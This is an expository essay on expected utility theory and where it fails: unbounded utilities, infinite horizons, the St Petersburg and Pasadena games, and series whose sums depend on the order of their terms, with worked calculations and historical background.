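# When expected utility is undefined: unbounded utilities, infinite horizons and sums that do not converge

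## Expected utility and how its sum can fail to exist

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when it does not know what its options will lead to. The agent assigns a utility, which is a number, to each possible outcome. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then prefers the option with the largest total. Pascal and Fermat worked out expected values for games of chance in 1654, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the modern theory its axioms in 1944.

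The sum that defines expected utility is always a finite number when there are finitely many outcomes, but it may not be when there are infinitely many. It can be infinite, as in the St Petersburg game that Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713, or it can have no value at all. The same problem arises for an agent that collects benefits over an infinite future. In such cases the theory fails to rank some options, or ranks options as equal when one is plainly better.

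### Outcomes, lotteries and mixtures

An outcome is one way things may turn out, in as much detail as matters to the agent. A utility function $u$ assigns a real number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A lottery, or gamble, is a probability distribution over outcomes. If a lottery $L$ gives outcomes $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, its expected utility is

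$$EU(L) = p_1 u(x_1) + p_2 u(x_2) + \cdots + p_n u(x_n).$$

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how utilities can be derived from preferences. An agent prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff at which the agent is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4.

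Suppose a lottery gives Amsterdam with probability 0.5, Bangkok with probability 0.2 and Cardiff with probability 0.3. Its expected utility is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.45$. This is less than Bangkok's utility of 0.75, so the agent would rather have Bangkok for certain. The choice of 0 and 1 as end points is arbitrary. If the three cities instead have utilities 1, 4 and 5, the lottery has expected utility 2.8 and Bangkok has utility 4, so the ranking is the same.

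A mixture is a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries. For example, a fair coin toss might give the agent the lottery above on heads and Bangkok on tails. The overall chances are then 0.25 for Amsterdam, 0.6 for Bangkok and 0.15 for Cardiff, and the expected utility is 0.6, halfway between the lottery's 0.45 and Bangkok's 0.75. The expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts, as long as those expected utilities are finite.

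### The four axioms

An agent could value lotteries in some other way, for instance by looking only at the worst outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the weighted sum from conditions on preferences alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
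- Transitivity: if $L$ is at least as good as $M$, and $M$ at least as good as $N$, then $L$ is at least as good as $N$.
- Continuity: if $L$ is at least as good as $M$, and $M$ at least as good as $N$, then some mixture of $L$ and $N$ is exactly as good as $M$.
- Independence: $L$ is at least as good as $M$ exactly when a mixture of $L$ with any third lottery $N$ is at least as good as the mixture of $M$ with $N$ in the same proportions (where $L$ and $M$ have some positive probability).

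Infinite values threaten the continuity axiom most directly. Many people feel that ten dollars isn't worth any risk of death, however small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

For a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries as the agent does. The proof extends the holiday example. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets utility 1. Continuity implies that each outcome in between is exactly as good as some mixture of the best and the worst, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best in that mixture. Independence implies that replacing an outcome in a lottery with its matching mixture makes the lottery neither better nor worse. Once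 every outcome has been replaced, the lottery contains only the best and the worst, and the chance of the best is the original lottery's expected utility.

This argument takes one swap for each outcome in the lottery, so it never finishes if there are infinitely many. *Expected Utility without Continuity* (Spinu and Wakker, 2012) explains that the axioms tie a lottery's value to its expected utility only when the lottery has finitely many outcomes. Suppose there is an outcome of utility $n$ for every whole number $n$, and let $G$ be the lottery that gives utility $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$. Its expected utility is 2. An agent could still value $G$ at 100, value every finite lottery at its expected utility, and value mixtures of these by weighted averages. It would violate none of the four axioms on that collection of lotteries.

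*Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1975) adds axioms that close the gap. Spinu and Wakker restate them as two conditions. Under the first, a lottery that is certain to give something at least as good as $y$ is itself at least as good as $y$, and likewise for "at most as good". The second applies to lotteries cut off at the top, meaning conditioned on a result no better than some outcome $x$. If the agent strictly prefers a lottery to some finite lottery, then for some $x$ the cut-off version must still be at least as good as the finite one. (A mirror-image condition covers cuts at the bottom.) An agent that values $G$ at 100 violates the second condition, because it prefers $G$ to a sure utility of 50 even though every cut-off version of $G$ has an expected utility below 2.

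### The four cases of an infinite sum

For a lottery with infinitely many outcomes, the standard definition of expected utility splits the sum into two parts. The positive part, $E^+$, adds up the products $p_n u(x_n)$ for the outcomes with positive utility. The negative part, $E^-$, does the same for the outcomes with negative utility, with the minus signs removed. Neither part can decrease as terms are added, so each either converges to a finite number or grows without bound, regardless of the order of the terms. Expected utility is $E^+ - E^-$, unless both parts are infinite, in which case it is undefined.

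There are four cases. In the examples below, outcome $n$ always has probability $2^{-n}$, and only the utilities change.

| Utilities of outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4, … | Terms of the sum | $E^+$ | $E^-$ | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1, … | 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/8 − 1/16 + … | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2, −1, 8, −1, … | 1 − 1/4 + 1 − 1/16 + … | infinite | 1/3 | plus infinity |
| −2, 1, −8, 1, … | −1 + 1/4 − 1 + 1/16 − … | 1/3 | infinite | minus infinity |
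| 2, −4, 8, −16, … | 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … | infinite | infinite | undefined |

Assigning a value such as zero to infinity minus infinity does not solve the problem. Removing the initial 1 from the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … leaves both the positive and negative parts infinite, so the rule would still give zero, even though the lottery has lost a contribution of 1.

A sum converges absolutely if it stays finite when we replace each term with its absolute value. For expected utility, the sum of absolute values is $E^+ + E^-$, so the sum converges absolutely exactly when both parts are finite. A sum that converges, but not absolutely, is called conditionally convergent. For example, the running totals of 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … are 1, 0.5, 0.833, 0.583 and so on, and they approach the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. But the positive terms alone, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, add up to infinity, and the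 negative terms alone add up to minus infinity. Reordering the terms of a conditionally convergent sum can make it converge to any value. Since the outcomes of a lottery have no natural order, a lottery with these terms has no expected utility under the standard definition. Rewards that arrive one after another do have a natural order, so a conditionally convergent sum over time is less suspect than one over outcomes.

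### Infinite utility, unbounded utility and infinite expectation

Four distinct problems are easily confused: a single outcome with infinite utility, utilities that are finite but unbounded, an infinite expectation, and an undefined expectation. A remedy for one may not help with another.

In Pascal's Wager, the classic example of a single outcome with infinite utility, eternal life has infinite value, so any chance of it outweighs every finite stake. This violates Continuity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* shows with three prizes, which are one dollar, two dollars and a prize of infinite utility. Continuity requires some mixture of the one-dollar prize and the infinite prize to be exactly as good as two dollars. But a mixture is better than two dollars if it gives any positive chance of the infinite prize, and worse if it gives none.

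Allowing utilities of plus and minus infinity also leads to violations of Independence. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) illustrates this with three coin flips that all yield infinite utility on heads. On tails, the first yields 0, the second 10,000 and the third −10,000. All three have infinite expected utility, so an agent that goes by expected utility alone is indifferent among them, but Independence requires it to prefer a flip with a better outcome on tails.

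Utility can be infinite and still have a highest value. In *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, a long and happy life can have infinite utility and be the best possible outcome. The economist Robert Aumann objected to unbounded utilities because, however small the chance, some prize would be good enough that the agent would give up a long and happy life for that chance of getting it. This objection doesn't apply if nothing is better than the long and happy life.

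Unbounded finite utilities are the reverse situation: every outcome has an ordinary number, but the numbers have no limit. This alone does no harm. The lottery $G$, with utility $n$ at probability $2^{-n}$, has the expected utility

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{4} + \frac{3}{8} + \frac{4}{16} + \cdots = 2.$$

Adding the chances of getting at least 1, at least 2, at least 3 and so on confirms this, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Whether the expectation is finite depends on how fast the probabilities fall compared with how fast the utilities rise. With the same probabilities, utilities of $n^2$ give an expectation of 6 and utilities of $1.9^n$ give 19. With utilities of $2^n$, the payoffs of the St Petersburg game, every term equals 1, so the expectation is infinite even though each prize is finite.

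An agent with unbounded utility may assign finite expected utility to some lotteries, but there is always a lottery for which it cannot. If its utilities have no upper limit, there are outcomes worth at least 2, 4, 8, and so on. A lottery that gives these outcomes probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … has infinite expected utility, because each outcome adds at least 1 to the sum. A theory that gives every conceivable lottery a finite expected utility must therefore make utility bounded. Spinu and Wakker cite a theorem of this kind by Delbaen, Drapeau and Kupper, in which the agent ranks all lotteries over an interval of outcomes. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, in which the agent supplies its own probabilities, also implies that utility is bounded. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) attributes this to the fact that Savage's agent has preferences over every possible assignment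 of outcomes to states of the world, and that those states can be divided into infinitely many events that the agent does not rule out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms among those that require bounded utility, because Continuity excludes infinite values. This claim is too strong for lotteries with finitely many outcomes. An agent that faces only such lotteries and assigns utility $n$ to outcome $n$ satisfies all four axioms, yet its utility is unbounded. Fishburn's axioms also allow unbounded utility over some infinite lotteries. Whether utility must be bounded therefore depends on which lotteries the agent has to rank.

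An expectation is undefined only when the positive and negative parts of its sum are both infinite, whereas one infinite part is enough to make it infinite. If every outcome has finite utility, an undefined expectation requires utilities that are unbounded both above and below. An agent for whom nothing is worse than −100 never faces an undefined expectation, because its $E^-$ cannot exceed 100. It can still face two options whose expected utilities are both plus infinity, so comparing expected utilities does not rank one above the other.

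### Across outcomes and across time

So far the sum has run across possible outcomes. It can also fail inside a single outcome, if the value of that outcome is itself a sum of infinitely many pieces. Meacham, in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, writes expected utility as a double sum, with an inner sum over the pieces of value within each outcome and an outer sum over outcomes, weighted by probability. The pieces can be people or moments. In one of his cases, which involves no uncertainty, infinitely many babies each have utility 2, and someone can choose to steal candy from one of them, which would lower that baby's utility to 1. The total does not converge with or without the theft, so comparing expected utilities does not show that the theft is worse.

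Meacham also distinguishes both failures from a problem that arises even when the sums converge. If an agent can name any whole number and receive that much utility, every option has a finite value, but none is best.

For an agent that acts over time, the pieces are rewards. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment, which is everything outside the agent, responds with an observation and a reward, a number that measures how good that step was. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do after each possible history of actions, observations and rewards. A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every way the future may go, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a lottery whose outcomes are whole histories. Each history contains a reward stream $r_1, r_2, r_3, \ldots$, and the simplest measure of a policy is the expected total

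$$V = E\left[\,r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \cdots\,\right].$$

Suppose a machine pays a reward of 1 at each step and breaks down permanently after each payment with probability 1/2. It pays $n$ in total with probability $2^{-n}$, which is the lottery $G$ again, and the expected total is 2. If the machine never breaks down, the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite with certainty. A machine that pays 2 at every step forever also has an infinite total, so a policy that runs it has no higher expected total than a policy that runs the machine paying 1 forever.

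## The St Petersburg game and infinite expected utility

The machine that never breaks down has an infinite total because it pays forever. A gamble can have an infinite expected value even if it ends within minutes and is certain to pay a finite prize. In the St Petersburg game, someone flips a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on flip $n$, the player wins $2^n$. The chance of this is $2^{-n}$, so the expected prize is

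$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 4 + 0.125 \times 8 + \cdots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \cdots = \infty.$$

If each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, an agent that maximises expected utility would pay any finite price to play once. But the game pays only $2 half of the time, and no more than $4 three-quarters of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result a paradox only in a loose sense, because no contradiction follows from it. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought few people would pay even $25 to play, and the chance of winning more than that is 1 in 16.

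The high price can also be defended without mentioning infinity, using an argument that Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, take from Alan Hájek and Harris Nover. A shortened game that pays nothing if the first $n$ flips are all tails has an expected prize of $n$. The full game never pays less than the shortened one and sometimes pays more, so it must be worth more than $n$. Since this holds for every $n$, the full game is worth more than any finite amount.

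The average prize also does not converge over many plays. In a simulation in an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, the average win jumped to about $5 after some 200 plays, fell slightly, and jumped again each time a rare large prize came up. It was about $7.75 after roughly 20,000 plays. The jumps become rarer, but they raise the average higher and higher.

### The Bernoullis and Cramer

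Nicolaus Bernoulli first posed the problem with a die, in a letter to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort. *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013) collects the letters that followed. A player rolls until a six appears and wins 1 coin if it appears on the first roll, 2 if on the second, and so on. Nicolaus called the player's expectation $x$. The player has a one in six chance of winning 1 coin on the first roll. Otherwise the player faces the same game with every prize one coin higher, which is worth $x + 1$. So $x = (1 + 5(x+1))/6$, which gives $x = 6$.

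He then let the prizes double: 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A player who misses the six now faces the same game with every prize doubled, which is worth $2x$. The equation becomes $x = (1 + 10x)/6$, which gives $x = -1/4$, although the player can't lose anything. Nicolaus took the negative answer as a sign that the expectation was "more than infinity", and he also got an infinite sum by adding up the series. Montmort had first replied that the problems presented no difficulty. When he saw this calculation, he could not believe that the expectation was infinite, but he agreed that the matter deserved investigation. He later promised a full treatment but put it off.

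Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin in 1728. His prizes were 1, 2, 4 and so on, half of those in the modern game. He thought no sensible person would give even 20 coins to play, because sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. He first assumed that any sum above $2^{24}$ coins, about 17 million, is worth only as much as $2^{24}$ coins. The first 24 terms of the expected value then contribute 1/2 each, the rest add up to 1, and the game is worth 13 coins. Cramer admitted that 100 million coins give more pleasure than 10 million, so he also tried letting the value of money grow as its square root. The expected value is then about 1.7 units of pleasure, the same as from 2.9 coins.

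Nicolaus objected that people refuse to pay 20 coins because they are almost sure to lose money, and that they would refuse even if a vast fortune were of great use to them. He proposed treating very small chances as zero. If chances of 1/32 or less are treated this way, Cramer's game is worth 2 coins. Nicolaus conceded that nobody could say exactly how small a chance must be to count as zero. Cramer answered that his own method had the advantage here, because he could ask himself how much money would satisfy him but could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

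The game is named after St Petersburg, where Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, worked and where the academy's journal published his solution in 1738. *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, as the paper was titled in its 1954 translation, proposes that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. If wealth is $x$, a gain of $dx$ adds $b\,dx/x$ for some constant $b$, and adding up such gains makes utility logarithmic in wealth. On this scale, going from $1,000 to $2,000 adds as much utility as going from $1 million to $2 million.

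If we ignore prior wealth and use the natural logarithm, the modern game has expected utility

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 2^{-n} \ln 2^n = \ln 2 \left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{4} + \frac{3}{8} + \cdots\right) = 2 \ln 2 = \ln 4.$$

The sum in brackets equals 2, since it is the expected utility of the lottery $G$ from the previous section. Because $\ln 4$ is the utility of having 4, the game is worth the same as receiving 4 for certain.

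Daniel did count prior wealth, and his prizes were half as large. He found the game worth 2 ducats to a player who owns nothing, about 3 to a player with 10 ducats, about 4 with 100 and about 6 with 1,000. He counted the power to earn as part of wealth. He observed that a beggar who takes in ten ducats a year would hardly accept fifty on condition of never earning money again, so the beggar's wealth isn't really zero. Nicolaus admired the theory but thought it didn't address his question, which was how much one player owes another for the game to be fair. The pleasure either player gets from the money didn't seem relevant to him.

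### Menger's construction

The logarithm makes the sum converge only because the prizes grow too slowly. In an essay translated as *The role of uncertainty in economics* (1979), the mathematician Karl Menger showed that the sum diverges again if the prizes grow fast enough. He had essentially finished the essay by 1923 but did not publish it until 1934.

His construction is the one by which the previous section showed that unbounded utility always allows some lottery with an infinite expectation. If a utility function $u$ has no upper limit, then for every $n$ there is a prize $x_n$ with $u(x_n) \geq 2^n$, and paying $x_n$ when the first heads comes on flip $n$ makes the sum diverge again. For the square root, prizes of $4^n$ are enough. For the natural logarithm, prizes of $e^{2^n}$ have utilities of exactly $2^n$:

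| Flip of first heads | Probability | Prize | Utility of prize | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 7.39 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 54.6 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2,981 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8.9 million | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 79 trillion | 32 | 1 |

The method fails against Cramer's first answer. If nothing is worth more than $2^{24}$ coins, no prize can have a utility of $2^{25}$, and the sum stays finite. Menger concluded that utility has to be bounded.

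Because of this construction, modern versions of the game usually state the prizes directly in utility. One might doubt that there are enough good things to supply these prizes, since money surely loses its appeal at some point. The economist Robert Aumann replied that a prize could be an open-ended activity, such as entering a monastery or doing research with possibly spectacular results, rather than a quantity of goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests days in heaven, since it isn't clear why each further day should be worth less than the one before.

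Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, disputes Menger's conclusion, which the economist Kenneth Arrow had summarised as showing that the player would pay any finite amount for the game. Peters objects that Menger calculated the utility of the prizes but left out the utility lost by paying for the ticket. With logarithmic utility, that loss grows without limit as the price approaches the player's entire wealth. Daniel Bernoulli subtracted the utility lost in buying the ticket from the expected gain in utility from the prizes. On that rule, a player shouldn't give up a whole fortune for any game. Bernoulli himself concluded that only a simpleton risks everything, however large the possible gain.

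Peters is right that an agent with logarithmic utility won't pay just any price. But the prizes still have infinite expected utility, and so does buying a ticket at any price that can't ruin the buyer. Menger set the prizes in his game at $We^{2^n} - W$ for a player with wealth $W$, so the smallest prize is about 6.4 times the player's wealth. If the player can borrow, buying a ticket has infinite expected utility at any price below $We^2$, about 7.4 times $W$.

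The objection also depends on the logarithm having no lower limit. An agent whose utility is the square root of its wealth loses only $\sqrt{W}$ by giving up everything, so it would exchange its whole fortune for a game with prizes of $4^n$. Adding the missing price term therefore does not solve the problem for unbounded utility in general. Seidl (2012), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, sides with Menger and regards the other solutions as disguised attempts to justify bounded utility.

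### The ties that infinity creates

Suppose that someone accepts the verdict and is willing to pay any price, as Hájek and Nover think reasonable. Expected utility still cannot guide this person's choices among options that include the game. Let $X$ be the St Petersburg game with prizes of $2^n$ units of utility, and compare it with three others:

- $X + 1$, which pays one unit more than $X$ however the coin lands. Mark Colyvan introduced it in 2008 as the Petrograd game.
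- $2X$, which pays twice as much as $X$ however the coin lands.
- A one-half chance of playing $X$, and otherwise nothing.

All four have infinite expected utility. As Meacham notes in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, infinity plus any finite number is infinity, and so is infinity times any positive number. An agent that ranks options by expected utility is therefore indifferent among the four. It is also indifferent between playing $X$ for certain and playing it only if a separate coin lands heads a million times in a row.

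The first two ties violate dominance, the principle that an option is better if it turns out better in every case. The Petrograd game always pays one unit more than $X$. The advantage of $2X$ over $X$ grows with the number of flips and is more than a trillion units if the first heads comes on flip 40. The ties also violate stochastic dominance, which compares options only by their chances of reaching each level of utility. $X$ and the Petrograd game have the same chance of paying at least 2, but the Petrograd game has a higher chance of paying at least 3.

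Independence fails as well. $X$ is better than nothing, so Independence requires a half chance of $X$ with a half chance of $X$ to be better than a half chance of nothing with a half chance of $X$. The first mixture is $X$ and the second is the last game on the list, but expected utility ranks them equal. A smaller change also produces a violation. If we raise only the prize for heads on the first flip, from 2 to 3, we improve one part of a mixture and leave the other part alone. The new game should therefore be better than $X$, but it has the same infinite expected utility.

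Continuity fails as it does in Pascal's Wager, though here no single outcome has infinite utility. No mixture of $X$ and nothing is exactly as good as a sure 4, because any positive chance of $X$ makes the mixture better. Completeness and Transitivity still hold, because the agent ranks all gambles with infinite expectation equally, above all others.

It might seem that a finer kind of number would remove the ties, one in which infinity plus 1 is larger than infinity. Nicolaus's method shows what such a repair would have to give up. After a first flip of tails, the player faces the same game with every prize doubled. So $X$ is itself a mixture, with a half chance of 2 and a half chance of $2X$. Let $v$ be the value of $X$. If doubling every prize doubles a game's value, and the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts, then

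$$v = \frac{1}{2} \cdot 2 + \frac{1}{2} \cdot 2v = 1 + v.$$

No number satisfies this equation if adding 1 always makes a difference. A theory that ranks the Petrograd game above $X$ by giving it the value $v + 1$ must therefore reject either the doubling rule or the averaging rule. Some theories avoid this problem by comparing gambles directly instead of giving each one a value.

Russell and Isaacs find a further problem with pricing the game. The game is worth more than every finite prize. If something else were also worth more than every finite prize, perhaps true love or a priceless work of art, keeping it would be better than exchanging it for the game, because the game is certain to pay only a finite prize. So nothing that could actually happen is exactly as good as the game, and any offer for a ticket is too low or too high. A ticket holder is also certain to be disappointed, since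 the ticket was worth more to them than any prize it could pay, and a clever trader can exploit this.

### Whether anyone could pay the prizes

In a letter of 1731, before he arrived at his published solution, Daniel Bernoulli called the problem too vague to answer until he knew how much the other player could pay. Nicolaus had already rejected this approach, asking how much a player who was already bound to play should pay to be released immediately. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey revived Daniel's objection in the twentieth century, writing that anyone who offers the game is a liar, because nobody has an unlimited bank.

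If the bank's money is limited, the game's expected value is finite, and it is small even when the bank is large. Suppose the bank has $2^{40}$ dollars, about 1.1 trillion, and pays all of it if the first 40 flips are tails. The first 40 terms of the sum contribute 1 each. The run of 40 tails has probability $2^{-40}$ and pays $2^{40}$, so it contributes 1 more, and the game is worth 41 dollars. In general, a bank of $2^m$ dollars makes the game worth $m + 1$ dollars, so doubling the bank adds only one dollar. A bank of $2^{25}$ dollars, about 34 million, makes the game worth 26 dollars, which is close to Hacking's estimate of what people would pay.

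This may well explain why real people would offer so little, but it is weaker as a defence of expected utility theory. The older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out that the capped game is a different game, and a theory of rational choice ought to handle the original sensibly. The current edition adds that the bank doesn't need unlimited funds before the flips, since it will owe only a finite sum once they are over and could raise the money then. A central bank could print it, although Jeffrey replied that the inflation would make the largest prizes worth much less. The game doesn't need unlimited time either. A single dart thrown at a line from 0 to 1 could replace the coin flips, with a prize of 2 if it lands in the first half, 4 if it lands in the next quarter, 8 in the next eighth, and so on.

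Hájek and Michael Smithson make a stronger reply. An agent may be almost certain that the bank has a limit, but if it gives any positive probability $c$ to the bank being able to pay every prize, the offer is worth at least $c$ times infinity, which is infinite. To escape, the agent must be certain that there is some limit. Even that may not be enough if it doesn't know what the limit is. Let $h_k$ be the agent's probability that the bank has at least $2^k$, and suppose the bank's funds have nothing to do with how the coin lands. Averaging $m + 1$ over the possible limits gives the offer an expected value of

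$$1 + h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + \cdots$$

If $h_k = 1/k$, this sum is infinite, even though the agent is certain that the bank has a limit and gives it only a 1 in 40 chance of having a trillion dollars. If $h_k = 1/k^2$, the sum is about 2.6. The probabilities don't have to fall very fast relative to the bank's size for the sum to be finite, since each step from $k$ to $k + 1$ doubles the amount.

Larger prizes require the probabilities to fall much faster. Suppose the prizes are $4^n$ units of utility, and whoever offers the game gives either the whole prize or nothing. The agent's probability that $2^k$ units are available is still $1/k^2$. Since $4^n = 2^{2n}$, its probability that a prize of $4^n$ is available is $1/(2n)^2$. The terms of the sum are $2^{-n} \cdot 4^n / (2n)^2 = 2^n/4n^2$, which grow without limit. To keep every game of this kind finite, the probability that a prize of utility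 $U$ is available must fall at least as fast as $C/U$, for some constant $C$. The expected utility can then never exceed $C$. If the probability falls more slowly, Menger's method makes the sum diverge again, because for each $n$ there is a prize large enough that its utility, multiplied by the probability that it is available, is at least $2^n$.

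## The Pasadena game and sums that depend on their order

The St Petersburg game has only gains, so its expected value is infinite in whatever order someone adds up the terms. If a game has ever larger losses as well as ever larger gains, it may have no expected value at all. Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, describe such a game, which they call the Pasadena game. The coin flips are the same as in the St Petersburg game, but if the first heads comes on flip $n$, the player receives

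$$(-1)^{n-1}\,\frac{2^n}{n}$$

units of utility. This is a gain if $n$ is odd and a loss if $n$ is even. The chance of stopping on flip $n$ is $2^{-n}$, which cancels the $2^n$ in the payoff, so each outcome contributes $1/n$ to the sum with alternating signs.

| Flip of first heads | Probability | Payoff | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 | 0.5 |
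| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 | 0.583 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 1/5 | 0.783 |
| 6 | 1/64 | −32/3 | −1/6 | 0.617 |

A single play looks harmless. The player wins two times out of three, and loses more than 4 units only once in 48 plays.

### Rearranging the series

In the order of the flips, the running totals approach the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. This series was the earlier example of conditional convergence. Its gains and its losses each add up to infinity on their own.

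Suppose that someone instead adds one gain, then two losses, then the next gain, and so on:

$$\left(1 - 1/2 - 1/4\right) + \left(1/3 - 1/6 - 1/8\right) + \cdots$$

The third group consists of a gain of 1/5 and losses of 1/10 and 1/12. Every term of the original series still appears exactly once. Combining each gain with the loss right after it gives $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$, then $1/3 - 1/6 = 1/6$, then $1/5 - 1/10 = 1/10$. The series becomes

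$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{6} - \frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{10} - \frac{1}{12} + \cdots,$$

which is the original series with every term halved. The total is therefore half of $\ln 2$, about 0.35.

If the terms are reordered so that $p$ gains alternate with $q$ losses, the sum is $\ln 2 + \frac{1}{2}\ln(p/q)$. Two gains for each loss give about 1.04, one gain for every four losses gives exactly 0, and one gain for every five losses gives about −0.11. The game therefore looks favourable, neutral or unfavourable depending on the order.

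By Riemann's rearrangement theorem, the terms of any conditionally convergent series can be reordered so that the series converges to any chosen number or diverges to plus or minus infinity. The proof shows how to construct the order. To reach 1.5, we add gains until the total passes 1.5, which takes three terms and gives $1 + 1/3 + 1/5 = 1.533$. We then add losses until the total falls below 1.5. Subtracting 1/2 is enough and leaves 1.033. We add the gains from 1/7 to 1/15 to reach 1.522, subtract 1/4, and continue in the same way.

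The recipe can always continue, because the unused gains always add up to infinity, as do the unused losses. It therefore eventually uses every term. After the first crossing, the total is never further from 1.5 than the size of the last term that carried it across, and these terms shrink towards zero. The total grows to infinity instead if we add gains until it passes 1, then one loss, then gains until it passes 2, then one loss, and so on.

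### Why the lottery has no order of its own

A lottery consists of outcomes and their probabilities, and neither determines which outcome to count first. Nover and Hájek illustrate this with a stack of cards, each showing the payoff for one possible outcome. If someone drops the cards and picks them up in a different order, the game is the same, since each outcome still has the same payoff, but adding up the terms in the new order may give a different total. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, list the outcomes in a row with no first entry. A gain of 2 is in the middle, with the other gains to its right and the losses to its left.

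The standard definition of expected utility does not require the outcomes to be ordered, but the Pasadena game has no expected utility because the positive and negative parts of the sum are both infinite. Tarsney (2019) notes in *Exceeding Expectations* that this makes the game incomparable with any guaranteed finite payoff. The theory does not determine whether an agent should pay a million units to play the game or a million units to avoid it. Nover and Hájek accept that the expectation formally does not exist, but they object that a theory of choice ought to provide some guidance about a game with such simple rules.

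They sharpen the complaint with the Altadena game, which pays one unit more than the Pasadena game however the coin lands. Its first four payoffs are 3, −1, 11/3 and −3. Anyone would therefore rather play Altadena. But its gains and losses also each add up to infinity, so it has no expected utility either. Although expected utility wrongly ranked the Petrograd game equal to the St Petersburg game, it does not rank Altadena against Pasadena at all.

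Mark Colyvan, in *No expectations* (2006), recommends dominance reasoning wherever expected utility fails, and accepts that rational choice needs more than one rule. This gives the right answer for Altadena, but dominance applies to few pairs of options. Suppose Altadena paid one unit less than Pasadena if the first heads came on flip 100, and one unit more otherwise. Neither game would then pay more in every case, even though the exception would occur only about once in $10^{30}$ plays. Dominance also can't settle whether to play Pasadena at all, since the player may win or lose.

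### How the problem spreads to other options

The Pasadena game can affect a choice even if it is only a remote possibility. Suppose an option leads to the Pasadena game with probability $p$, and to something else otherwise. The positive part of the option's expected utility is at least $p$ times the positive part for the Pasadena game, which is infinite. The same is true of the negative part. The option's expected utility is therefore undefined for any $p$ above zero, whatever else the option leads to.

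Suppose an agent can choose between 100 units and nothing, but either way has a one-in-a-trillion chance of having to play the Pasadena game instead. Both options have undefined expected utilities, so the agent can no longer justify taking the 100 units by comparing expected utilities. It can still justify that choice with the Independence axiom, because the two options are mixtures that differ only in the part that gives 100 units or nothing.

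Independence no longer determines what the agent should do if the choice changes the chance of playing. Suppose that taking the 100 units leaves the chance at one in a trillion, while taking nothing raises it to two in a trillion. Under independence, the agent can ignore the one-in-a-trillion chance that both options share. The agent is then choosing between 100 units and an extra chance of about one in a trillion of playing the Pasadena game. The agent should take the 100 units unless the game is worth more than about 100 trillion units. That value seems absurdly high for a game that pays more than 7 units only once in 96 plays on average, but expected utility theory does not rule it out.

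The agent's expected utilities stay defined only if it is certain that it will never face the Pasadena game or any gamble like it. Hájek and Smithson use the same reasoning to answer the objection that the bank has limited funds.

### The order of the flips and the alternating game

The coin tosses happen in a definite order, which might seem to be the right order for the sum. Baker (2007), in *Putting Expectations In Order*, argues that decision theory is sensitive to order and should be. He also thinks the theory's problem with the Pasadena game is that it gives several conflicting verdicts, not that it gives none. Under the standard definition, however, it does give none, and there are conflicting verdicts only if the total in each order counts as a verdict.

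If the order of the flips has priority, the Pasadena game is worth $\ln 2$ and the Altadena game is worth $1 + \ln 2$. But the flips only rule out outcomes in that order, and the player receives a single payoff, after the last flip. A machine could run the same lottery in another order. It would first determine, with a chance of 1/2, whether to pay 2. If not, it would determine whether to charge 2, then whether to charge 4, and only then whether to pay 8/3, with chances set so that every payoff keeps its original probability. Summing in the machine's order gives half of $\ln 2$. A defender of temporal order must then say that two games with exactly the same chances of the same payoffs differ in value.

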